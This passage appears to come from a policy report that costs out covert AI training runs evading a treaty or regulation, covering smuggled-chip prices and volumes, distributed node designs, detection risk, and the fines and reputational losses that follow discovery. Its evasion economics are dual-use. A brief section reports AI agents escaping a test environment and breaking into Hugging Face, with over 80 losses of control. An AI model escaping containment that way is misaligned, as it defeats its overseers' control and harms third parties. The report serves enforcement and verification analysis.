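The 10^25 FLOP run would need 3,200 H100e, or about 178 B300 servers. These would cost $98 million at the American price and $530 million at $3 million each (own calculation).

Some of this markup would exist in any hidden market. Sellers want compensation for legal risk, middlemen take a share, and the buyer gets no warranty. Nvidia said in April that it would not service or support B300 systems that reached restricted destinations.

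The scarcity behind the latest prices might not persist under a treaty that prohibited large training runs everywhere. Quotes in Shenzhen reflect demand from China's whole AI industry, including some very large technology companies. Many of these buyers would have no lawful use for more chips under the treaty, and prices could fall. But sellers would also leave the market. In China they can advertise export-controlled chips, whereas under the treaty selling unregistered chips would be illegal in both the buyer's and the seller's country. There might be too few sellers to establish a market price.

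A markup of 1.5x to 2x seems the best starting point for a covert developer that buys a few thousand chips. This range comes from completed sales in a market that American authorities were already trying to close. The quotes of 5x to 6x show how far prices can rise after a sudden crackdown, but they are a poor guide to the long-term average. A developer that kept chips it had bought lawfully before registration began would pay no markup and bear only the cost of their ageing.

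### How many chips smugglers have moved

A developer also needs to know whether enough chips are for sale. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity and about 3 percent of the world's.

The study estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, once from chips leaving the lawful supply chain and once from chips reaching Chinese buyers, since every smuggled chip must do both. The first estimate starts with published allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It reduces this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then divides by the share of smuggling that becomes public.

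The two largest cases involve Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, as did between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. A simplified calculation uses the midpoints of those ranges, which brings the allegations to about 190,000 H100e. Multiplying by 80 percent, the assumed accuracy of the reporting, leaves 152,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25 percent gives about 610,000 (own calculation). The full simulation draws thousands of random values for each input and gives a median of 530,000.

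The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, the simulation draws between 38 and 150 sellers, most of whom sell between 204 and 12,000 chips. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers obtain without a broker, which it assumes are about 18 percent of the total. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI averages the random draws from both simulations, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because its cases are better documented.

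Averaging the two estimates makes the final interval look more certain than it should. Their lower ends are 180,000 and 230,000, but the lower end of the combined estimate is 290,000. Averaging cancels out errors only when they are independent, and both simulations rely partly on the same news investigations and the same cases.

The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI based its median of 25 percent on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent of cases, and corporate fraud, where the figure is 33 percent. It gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote puts the upper end at 60. In the simplified calculation, a rate of 10 percent implies 1.5 million H100e, and a rate of 80 percent implies 190,000.

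The 25 percent is the share of smuggled computing capacity that eventually appears in an indictment or a news report, which is different from the risk of getting caught. Investigators who catch a repeat offender often uncover earlier shipments, so detection may come long after the chips have arrived. The chance of stopping a covert run before it finishes could therefore be much lower than 25 percent. But a developer that has to keep thousands of chips running in secret gives investigators more time to find it than a smuggler who sells the chips and moves on.

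*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, close to Epoch AI's figure of 169,000. The CNAS range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 online listings for export-controlled chips. Their stated stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, but CNAS considers those numbers unreliable. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about sellers from the CNAS model.

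Grunewald and Aird's earlier forecast for IAPS was far too low. They expected that a determined effort could smuggle about 5,500 chips in 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 280,000, about fifty times the forecast and above the top of the interval. The forecast assumed no new countermeasures, so stricter enforcement can't explain the error.

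Nvidia has also changed its position. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had followed the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking the company's advanced chips to China. Senators also asked about sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's statement confirms that smuggling exists but doesn't help to choose between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

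### When more money no longer buys more chips

If chips sell at a premium, a covert developer can buy as many as it can afford, but it pays more for each than it would in an open market. If sellers have only a limited number of chips, a higher bid merely takes them from another buyer. The developer must then do a smaller training run or wait until it has collected enough hardware. The share rule accounts only for the price premium.

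The table compares several training runs with the 480,000 H100e that smugglers brought into China in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. It is based on a guess that one covert developer could obtain a tenth of such a supply, or 4,000 H100e a month, which would already make the developer one of the largest buyers. The calculations are this report's own.

| Size of run | H100e for 90 days | Share of a year's supply | Time to collect |
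|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 3,200 | 0.7% | Under 1 month |
| 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) | 32,000 | 7% | 8 months |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 160,000 | 33% | More than 3 years |
| 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP (five times Grok 4) | 800,000 | 167% | Almost 17 years |

At 10^25 FLOP, the developer mainly has to pay a higher price. Single orders of 2,400 and 4,800 chips have gone through, so one or two purchases would be enough. At 10^26 FLOP, it would need about seven times as many chips as the larger order, and collecting them would take most of a year. A run the size of Grok 4 would take a third of all the chips that smugglers brought in for Chinese buyers that year. The table's last row shows a run at the frontier one year after Grok 4, assuming the usual rate of growth.

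A two-year training run needs only an eighth as many chips, so 4,000 H100e would be enough for 10^26 FLOP. A run with five times the training compute of Grok 4 would still require about 100,000 H100e, which would take two years to collect before the two years of training began. This schedule makes sense only if a treaty has slowed competitors down.

Large orders are also harder to fill discreetly. The order for 2,400 H100s, which went to an ordinary manufacturer of electrical appliances, was big enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Supply is concentrated, too. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 89 percent of all the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list of allegations (own calculation). If that is typical, closing one or two channels could remove most of the supply at once and leave a developer halfway through its purchases with a cluster too small for its plan.

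Even lawful buyers can't always get more chips by paying more. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that the main inputs for AI chips were sold out for much or all of 2026. Orders for the most advanced wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, were three times what it could produce, and some customers offered double the usual price to secure a place. The memory supplier Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of demand. When factories are full, a hidden buyer can only get chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else, and a missing shipment is easier to notice when someone is waiting for it.

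A treaty that tracked every new chip from the factory would tighten the limit further, since a secret project could use only chips that had escaped registration at the start or leaked out later. That stock would shrink as machines failed. Its size would depend mostly on how many chips a state could hide before registration began, which can't be estimated from today's grey-market prices.

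## Adding the costs together

Some of these costs raise the prices a covert developer pays, while others raise the quantity it needs to buy. The share rule applies to the higher prices. Needing more chips multiplies the total, because each extra chip also needs space, power and repairs and is bought at a markup. With middle values for every input, the premium is about 1.2x for one off-grid site with ordinary chips, 7x for 10^25 FLOP on small nodes and 60x for 10^26 FLOP on small nodes (own calculations).

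### The formula

premium = training overhead × (chip share × chip markup + site share × site markup + power share × power markup + staff share × staff markup)

A markup of 1 means the developer pays the ordinary price. The training overhead is the hardware a covert run needs, divided by what a single cluster would need for an equally good model. Any delay is additional. Epoch AI's cost model implies that servers account for 60 percent of the cost, buildings for 21 percent, power for 7 percent, and staff and upkeep for 4 percent. The other 8 percent is networking equipment, which we assume the developer buys at the ordinary price, so the sum in brackets includes a fixed 0.08.

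This example uses the middle values for 10^25 FLOP on small nodes and a declared cost of $100. Servers rise from $60 to $105, buildings from $21 to $31.50, power from $7 to $9.10, and staff from $4 to $8. Networking stays at $8, so the total is $161.60. The network of small nodes needs 4.16 times as much hardware as a single cluster, which brings the cost of the run to $672. Adding the two increases separately, $316 for extra hardware and $62 for higher prices, would give $478, which is almost 30 percent too low because it leaves out the higher prices on the extra hardware.

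### Inputs and results

The single site holds the 3,200 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP. The two dispersed networks have nodes of at most 16 H100e and train for about two years. Each premium compares the covert run with a declared run of the same length. Cells give the low, middle and high values. All totals are this report's own calculations.

| Input | One off-grid site, ordinary chips | 10^25 FLOP, small nodes | 10^26 FLOP, small nodes |
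|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hardware for an equally good model | 1 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 4 / 5 | 6 / 38 / 180 |
| Allowance for outages and breakdowns | 1 / 1.01 / 1.04 | 1.01 / 1.04 / 1.3 | 1.01 / 1.04 / 1.3 |
| Chip markup | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1.75 / 2.1 | 1 / 1.75 / 2.1 |
| Site markup | 1.25 / 1.5 / 1.85 | 1.25 / 1.5 / 1.85 | 1.25 / 1.5 / 1.85 |
| Power markup | 1.05 / 1.3 / 2.8 | 1.05 / 1.3 / 2.8 | 1.05 / 1.3 / 2.8 |
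| Staff markup | 1 / 1.5 / 2 | 1.5 / 2 / 3 | 1.5 / 2 / 3 |
| Sum in brackets | 1.06 / 1.15 / 1.34 | 1.08 / 1.62 / 2.04 | 1.08 / 1.62 / 2.04 |
| Premium | 1.06x / 1.16x / 1.4x | 3.3x / 6.7x / 13x | 6.5x / 64x / 480x |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the training overhead. For 10^25 FLOP, the extra hardware ranges from 3x, based on Rahman's hardware costs, to 5x after adjusting for model quality. For 10^26 FLOP, the same two figures are 38x and 180x. The low value of 6x is Epoch AI's naive estimate for 10,000 copies, which assumes that slow connections never leave the chips idle. We use 38x as the middle value because one of its two main errors raises it and the other lowers it. It probably overstates the time chips spend waiting, which would make it too high, but it ignores the poor proportions of the resulting model, which makes it too low.

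The high allowance for breakdowns applies to a network that can't return broken servers to the vendor and has no spares for two years. The chip markup ranges from 1x, for a developer that kept chips it had bought before registration began, to 2.1x, for the most expensive documented order. The low site markup accounts only for the site's small size, while the high one uses the top of the ranges for both size and secrecy. Nobody has published prices for 16-chip rooms, so the same site markup range applies to the nodes. The power markup combines a higher price per megawatt-hour with less efficient cooling. The high staff value for the nodes assumes twenty traveling technicians on double pay for every 3,200 chips.

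A declared run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million in computing, so the middle premiums correspond to about $13 million at one site and $74 million on small nodes. For 10^26 FLOP on small nodes, the middle premium corresponds to about $7 billion.

These inputs come from overlapping studies, so it is easy to count a cost twice. Rahman's hardware costs already include complete servers and networking, through factors of 1.64 and 1.23 taken from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The formula uses only the ratio of two hardware costs, in which these factors cancel out. That ratio already includes the time chips spend waiting for data, so adding the communication losses measured in real internet runs would count them twice. Repairs need a separate allowance because Rahman assumes that all nodes finish on time, and the chip markup needs one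 because he uses ordinary prices, such as $25,000 for an H100.

The formula still overstates the cost of power for the largest network, because its chips are idle most of the time and would draw less power than busy ones. If power use were proportional to the operations actually performed, the middle premium would fall from 64x to about 60x.

### Costs outside the formula

At today's rate of progress, collecting chips over a year adds about 12 percent of the declared cost, which raises the single site's premium from 1.16x to 1.28x. The network for 10^26 FLOP needs about 75,000 H100e, which would take 19 months to collect at 4,000 a month. Under a treaty that slowed hardware progress, ageing and interest would add only about 6 percent to the network's cost, but the model would arrive more than three and a half years after the first purchase (own calculations). A late model also earns less,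 but the premium excludes that loss because it is already counted as a reduction in the model's value.

Expensive borrowing can matter more than power, buildings and staff combined. It adds 15 to 35 percent, which would bring the single site's premium to between 1.3x and 1.6x.

The totals in the table also hold only if the developer can keep using its chips after the run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost only about $40 million in lost hardware value and electricity. If a developer had to abandon its chips after one run, the whole purchase price would count as a cost of that run. For the single site, 3,200 chips cost about $100 million, nine times the full computing cost of a declared run. Each tenth of the chips' price that the developer can't recover therefore adds about 0.9x to the premium (own calculation).

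A two-year run uses up about half of the hardware's value, so less is lost if the hardware is then written off. Writing it off would raise the middle premium for 10^25 FLOP on small nodes from 6.7x to about 12x (own calculation, using Epoch AI's annual charge of 24 percent of the purchase price). A developer that uses the same chips to run the finished model or train another avoids most of this loss. The totals in the table therefore fit an evader with a continuing program better than one that trains a single model and shuts down.

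Researchers' pay lowers the overall premium for secrecy, because the same team can design a model for one cluster or for a thousand nodes, and its cost doesn't grow with the training overhead. Cottier and colleagues examined GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost. If the share is 40 percent, a premium of 6.7x on computing becomes 4.4x on the whole project. Doubling the researchers' pay to keep them quiet would add only 0.4x.

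Running experiments openly can lower the premium further. Cottier and colleagues assume that a project, including failed attempts and tests, uses 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run. If the final run is half of the total and the developer can do the rest openly at ordinary cost, the project's premium falls from 4.4x to 2.7x (own calculation). Under the draft treaty, many of those experiments would need approval or be illegal, so 4.4x is the safer figure in that case.

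### Which inputs matter

The next table starts from the middle premium of 6.7x for 10^25 FLOP on small nodes and changes one input at a time (own calculations).

| Input | Range | Premium at low value | Premium at high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hardware for an equally good model | 3 to 5 | 5.0x | 8.4x |
| Chip markup | 1 to 2.1 | 4.9x | 7.6x |
| Outages and breakdowns | 1.01 to 1.3 | 6.5x | 8.4x |
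| Power markup | 1.05 to 2.8 | 6.6x | 7.2x |
| Site markup | 1.25 to 1.85 | 6.5x | 7.0x |
| Staff markup | 1.5 to 3 | 6.6x | 6.9x |

Power has the widest relative range of any input, but varying it changes the total by less than a tenth. Training overhead and the chip markup matter much more, and both could fall outside the ranges in the table. At the 5.5x chip markup that dealers in China were quoting in late 2026, the premium would be 16x.

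Connection speed has an even larger effect, because it determines the training overhead. Rahman calculates that the hardware for 10^25 FLOP costs $18.6 million at 300 megabits per second, $30.7 million at 100 and $118.6 million at 30. With the same adjustment for model quality, the premium would be about 5x at 300 megabits per second and above 25x at 30 (own calculation). Location matters less than this range suggests, because the hardware costs $34.3 million at average Chinese connection speeds and $30.7 million at average American speeds.

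For the single site, training overhead is close to 1x and the chips are ordinary, so buildings and power account for most of the small premium of 1.16x. If the developer has to buy its chips illegally, a markup of 1.75x raises the premium to 1.6x, and a markup of 5.5x raises it to 3.9x.

The cost shares are a minor source of error. Cottier and colleagues attribute 73 percent of hardware and energy costs to servers, 17 percent to networking and 9 percent to energy, while Epoch AI's shares on the same basis are about 80, 11 and 9 percent. Using Cottier and colleagues' older split lowers the middle premium for 10^25 FLOP on small nodes from 6.7x to 6.5x (own calculation).

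### Multiplying uncertain figures

The 6.7x figure is the product of six estimates. Several of them are assumptions with no market data behind them, so the result can't be distinguished from 5x or 9x. The middle values are there to show how the costs combine.

The range of 3.3x to 13x for 10^25 FLOP on small nodes assumes that all the inputs are at their low values together or at their high values together. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and a range of roughly 4x to 10x would be more reasonable (own calculation). But the errors are probably related, because a crackdown would make chips and loyal technicians more expensive and repairs slower at the same time. Epoch AI faced a similar problem in its smuggling study, which covered 2025 in three periods. Drawing each period's values independently would have made the yearly range too narrow, so the analysts added a random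 shock shared by all three. For the same reason, the wider range is safer here.

The ranges are wide, but the highest estimate for the single site, 1.4x, is still less than half the lowest for a 10^25 FLOP run on small nodes. No plausible combination of power prices and building costs would make the single site as expensive as the small nodes, though it could lose its cost advantage if the developer had to discard its chips after one short run.

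The high end of the range for 10^26 FLOP on small nodes is more than 70 times the low end, mainly because nobody has tested the training methods at that scale. The high end also depends on a quality adjustment, which uses a formula that researchers fitted to models trained with at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman warns that the estimate could be too high or too low as a result. The premium is probably above 6x, but a budget of $7 billion is only a rough illustration.

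### Cheap designs are easier to find

The single site costs least because everything is in one place, but this also gives an authority one large object to look for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, and might miss smaller ones. At one site, a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would draw 50 megawatts, and one of 10^25 FLOP would draw 5 megawatts.

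Detecting a secret data center by satellite depends on interpreting the image as well as on the site's size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite imagery as highly feasible for detecting construction, but cautions that analysts may struggle to tell a data center from other industrial buildings. To find a 5-megawatt site, an authority would rely more on permits, purchase records and informants.

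Ownership records are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, far more than the 3,200 the single site needs.

Spreading the hardware across many sites avoids a single conspicuous building, but each site adds a small risk of discovery. Rahman argues that a distributed operation needs far more people to buy, install and maintain its hardware, and each of them could report it. If each node independently has a 1 percent chance of being discovered per year, then over two years an authority has about a 50 percent chance of finding at least one of the 34 nodes that reach 10^25 FLOP. It is practically certain to find at least one of the 4,706 nodes that reach 10^26 FLOP. Even if the risk per node were only 1 in 10,000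 per year, the chance of finding at least one node in the larger network over two years would be 61 percent (own calculations).

The run could continue without that node, but Rahman expects that inspecting it could yield evidence that exposes the others. MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that all the technicians visiting tens of thousands of nodes would keep the run secret.

Between these extremes, four sites with 800 chips each would cost about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as a declared run if they used ordinary chips, and 1.8 to 2.1 times as much if they used chips bought at a 1.75x markup (own calculation). Each site would draw little more than a megawatt, but the developer would have to keep four buildings and four crews secret.

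An evader's total cost includes the premium and the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, so the option with the lowest premium may not be the cheapest. Moving a run of 10^25 FLOP from one site to 34 nodes costs about $60 million more at the middle values. A developer would pay that only if it reduced the expected penalty by more. For 10^26 FLOP, the extra cost is almost $7 billion, and the developer might be more likely to get caught than at a single site because it would have thousands of nodes to staff and supply.

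## Fines, criminal liability and lost reputation

A developer that trains in secret also risks penalties and lost trust if an authority finds out. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 punish developers that withhold required information, give false information or obstruct an investigation, but neither law forbids training a model above a certain size. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the EU. Prison terms come mainly from older laws on exports and fraud. In studies of other corporate misconduct, lost trust sometimes cost firms several times as much as the fines, but only when the misconduct hurt their customers or investors.

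### European fines

The EU's cap is in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the part of the AI Act that deals with fines for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for four kinds of conduct:

- breaking the Act's rules for such models, which include the duty to notify
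- withholding requested information or giving false, incomplete or misleading answers
- ignoring a measure the Commission has requested
- refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate

The Commission can fine a developer for negligence, so losing track of its FLOP is no excuse. It must consider the gravity and duration of the violation and keep the fine proportionate. A developer that sent its notice a month late would probably be fined far less than the maximum, while one that hid a run for two years and then lied about it could expect a much larger fine.

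The table compares the cap with the computing cost for three sizes of training run, at the earlier rate of $11 million per 10^25 FLOP and an exchange rate of $1.15 per euro (own calculations).

| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | 10^25 FLOP ($11 million) | 10^26 FLOP ($110 million) | Size of Grok 4 ($550 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $575 million | $17 million | 1.6x | 0.16x | 0.03x |
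| $2 billion | $60 million | 5.5x | 0.5x | 0.1x |
| $20 billion | $600 million | 55x | 5.5x | 1.1x |
| $400 billion | $12 billion | 1,100x | 110x | 22x |

The maximum fine depends on the size of the company, not the size of the training run. A start-up with rich investors and few sales could train a model the size of Grok 4 and risk a fine of only 3 percent of the computing cost. For one of the largest technology companies, the fine for the same violation could be 22 times the cost of the run.

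Losing the European market could be worse than the fine. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also allows interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings open, if there is initial evidence of a violation. If a company with $20 billion in turnover earned a tenth of it from the model's sales in the EU, a withdrawal would cost it $2 billion a year in sales, more than three times its maximum fine (own calculation).

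The regulation also makes it harder to keep a run hidden once an investigation starts. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also reopen a closed case if the provider misled it. The regulation sets time limits for fines, but a firm may still risk being fined for years after the run ends.

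Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Enforcement began only four months ago, so there is no track record to show how close fines will come to the cap.

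It is less clear whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the laboratory. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the duty to notify can arise during training, but Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that puts a model into service only for its own purposes can also sometimes avoid the Act's duties, but this exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

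A developer that plans to sell its model in the EU, or use it in its own European business, therefore seems to be covered. One that trains elsewhere and keeps the model out of the EU probably isn't, so it would have nothing to hide from the Commission.

### Fines in California and New York

SB 53 penalizes large developers for four things, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025): failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report a safety incident, and not following their own published safety framework. Fines depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require anyone to declare a training run, so a developer that kept one secret would break the law by omitting or falsifying required documents, not by the training itself. These documents include summaries of the risks from models it uses internally,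 which it submits to the state in confidence.

One such penalty is less than 1 percent of the $110 million computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. Penalties for ten violations would total 9 percent. Training at a single off-grid site adds about 16 percent, or $18 million, at the middle values (own calculations). A developer that refused to file its documents could therefore pay less than one that built a secret site to avoid filing them. The penalty also looks small beside the harm the law is meant to prevent. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

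Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier bill, SB 1047 from 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, according to *California's SB 53* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. For the $110 million run, the maximums would have been $11 million and $33 million (own calculation).

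New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows a similar pattern. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* says that the state's attorney general can sue large developers that fail to make required reports or that make false statements. Private parties can't sue under the Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

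AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828* (2026) also lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing disclosures. Over a two-year run, that comes to $730,000 (own calculation).

New York has also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold, so a well-funded start-up with less revenue could pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP without facing these penalties in either state.

Two federal proposals go further, though neither is law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to take part in a federal testing program. Developers that refused would pay at least $1 million a day, so 90 days of violation would cost at least $90 million, nearly as much as the computing for the run (own calculation). Under the Senate draft that would let the government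 block unsafe models, a developer could lose the entire value of a model it had already paid to train.

### Export controls and prison

The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has much heavier penalties. It punishes people who export, re-export or transfer controlled goods without the required license, and anyone who conspires with or helps them. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. In civil cases, which don't require proof of intent, the government can demand $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar a company from exporting American goods. The Act's regulations also forbid anyone to buy or use an item knowing that it was exported illegally.

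These penalties grow with the number of chips. The 3,200 chips for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $100 million, so the civil maximum would be $200 million, or 18 times the run's computing cost (own calculation). Actual settlements can be much lower. In 2023, the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to China's Huawei without a license. That was 27 percent of the value of the sales but, by the Commerce Department's estimate, more than twice Seagate's profit on them. At the same rate, the buyer or seller of the 3,200 chips would pay about $27 million (own calculation).

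But a company that buys its chips legally in the United States and uses them there doesn't violate export law, however large its training run. The long prison terms for export violations matter mainly to a covert developer that depends on smuggled chips, and to its suppliers.

Other criminal laws could apply to the concealment. Lying to a federal agency about a matter it is responsible for carries up to five years in prison, and securities fraud carries up to 25. A hidden network of small nodes for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost $7 billion by the middle estimate, and a publicly traded company would have trouble leaving that out of its accounts without misleading shareholders. A 10^25 FLOP run at one site costs about $13 million, which a large company might not need to disclose.

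The table lists what each law punishes.

| Law | Conduct it punishes | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Failing to notify, false or withheld information, refusing access or a requested measure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | In force |
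| New York RAISE Act | Failing to report, false statements | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US Export Control Reform Act | Exporting or transferring controlled goods without a license | Civil: twice the transaction's value or $300,000 (before inflation). Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison | In force |

### California's suit against OpenAI

A developer can also face claims under general laws that don't mention AI. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack in July in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about them. OpenAI says the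 suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California's case against OpenAI is about safeguards and public statements, and the state does not accuse the company of hiding a training run. But some of the allegations could also be made against a company that did. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. The California Attorney General also accuses the company of responding to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The state sued less than seven weeks after serving a subpoena on 30 September.

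California is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost $400,000 (own calculation). But courts can count violations of the state's consumer laws in other ways. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), over misleading marketing of pelvic implants, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million at $1,250 per violation, which implies about 240,000 violations (own calculation). The number was that high because the courts counted individual marketing communications. Courts could count violations in a similar way if a developer told millions of users it was following its safety rules while secretly breaking them.

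The state also wants OpenAI to pay back money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Unlike the fines in SB 53, this amount has no fixed cap and grows with the success of the business, though a court may reject the demand. Boone reports that OpenAI was already facing lawsuits from at least eight other states over harm to users of its chatbot. In one, the Florida Attorney General wants to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable.

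### How economists measure a lost reputation

A company that breaks the law may lose customers, pay more for loans or have to offer suppliers better terms. Economists can't observe all of these losses directly, so they estimate them from the company's share price. They first predict how the price would have moved on the day of the news, given the market as a whole. They then subtract the known costs from the unexpected drop:

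reputational loss = unexpected fall in market value − legal costs − correction of an inflated share price

Suppose a company worth $10 billion loses 5 percent of its value on a day when the market's movement would explain a loss of only 1 percent. The unexpected fall is $400 million. If investors expect $50 million in fines and the earlier price wasn't inflated by false information, the reputational loss is $350 million. In accounting fraud, the price drops partly because investors learn that the company was never worth as much as it claimed, so that part of the fall must also be subtracted.

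*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) applies this method to 585 American companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and reputational losses were more than 7.5 times as large. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar plus another $3.08 when the truth came out. Lost reputation accounted for $2.71 of the extra loss and legal penalties for $0.36. Reputational damage therefore made up about two-thirds of the total loss of $4.08 (own calculation).

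Armour, Mayer and Polo found a similar ratio in Britain in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). Among listed firms that the Financial Services Authority or the London Stock Exchange punished for breaking financial rules, reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines. British regulators didn't announce a case until they imposed the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine at the same time. This makes the estimate cleaner than those from American cases, where news often comes out in stages over several years.

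By contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found little or no reputational loss from 478 violations by listed American companies between 1980 and 2000. The companies' market value fell by only about as much as they had to pay in fines, damages and cleanup costs.

### Why only some misconduct damages trust

This is probably because victims of fraud can respond in ways that victims of pollution often can't. An investor who has read false accounts will demand a higher return next time, and a customer whom a bank has cheated can switch banks. People who live downstream from a polluting factory often buy nothing from it, so they have no business to withdraw, and the factory's customers still get the same product at the same price.

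The British study supports this explanation. It found that financial firms under the same regulators lost reputation when they had harmed customers or investors, but not when they had harmed third parties. The difference therefore can't come only from comparing banks with factories.

The ratios are still a poor basis for predicting the loss from a very large fine. They compare reputational losses with penalties that were often small, and nothing suggests that raising the maximum fine would increase reputational losses by nine times as much. The formula also attributes any unexplained loss to reputation, including losses caused by new doubts about the quality of management. The samples contain only companies that regulators caught and punished, which may have behaved worse than others.

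### Which case a hidden training run resembles

Hiding a training run from a regulator looks more like an environmental violation, at least at first. The reporting rule mostly protects members of the public, who would bear the risk of a dangerous model but have no contract with its developer. Customers may still get a good product, and investors might even welcome news that the company has a stronger model than they thought. The reputational loss could then be close to zero, leaving the fine and any withdrawal from the market as the main costs.

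The case looks more like fraud if the developer also deceived its shareholders or customers. A listed company might have told shareholders that it complied with AI regulation, or a cloud provider might have promised the same in contracts with business customers. A government agency that buys AI for sensitive work also has good reason to drop a supplier that lied to another part of the government.

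Employees can also leave after a scandal. If a company had to raise the pay of 1,000 researchers earning $500,000 each by 10 percent to keep them, it would spend an extra $50 million a year (own calculation).

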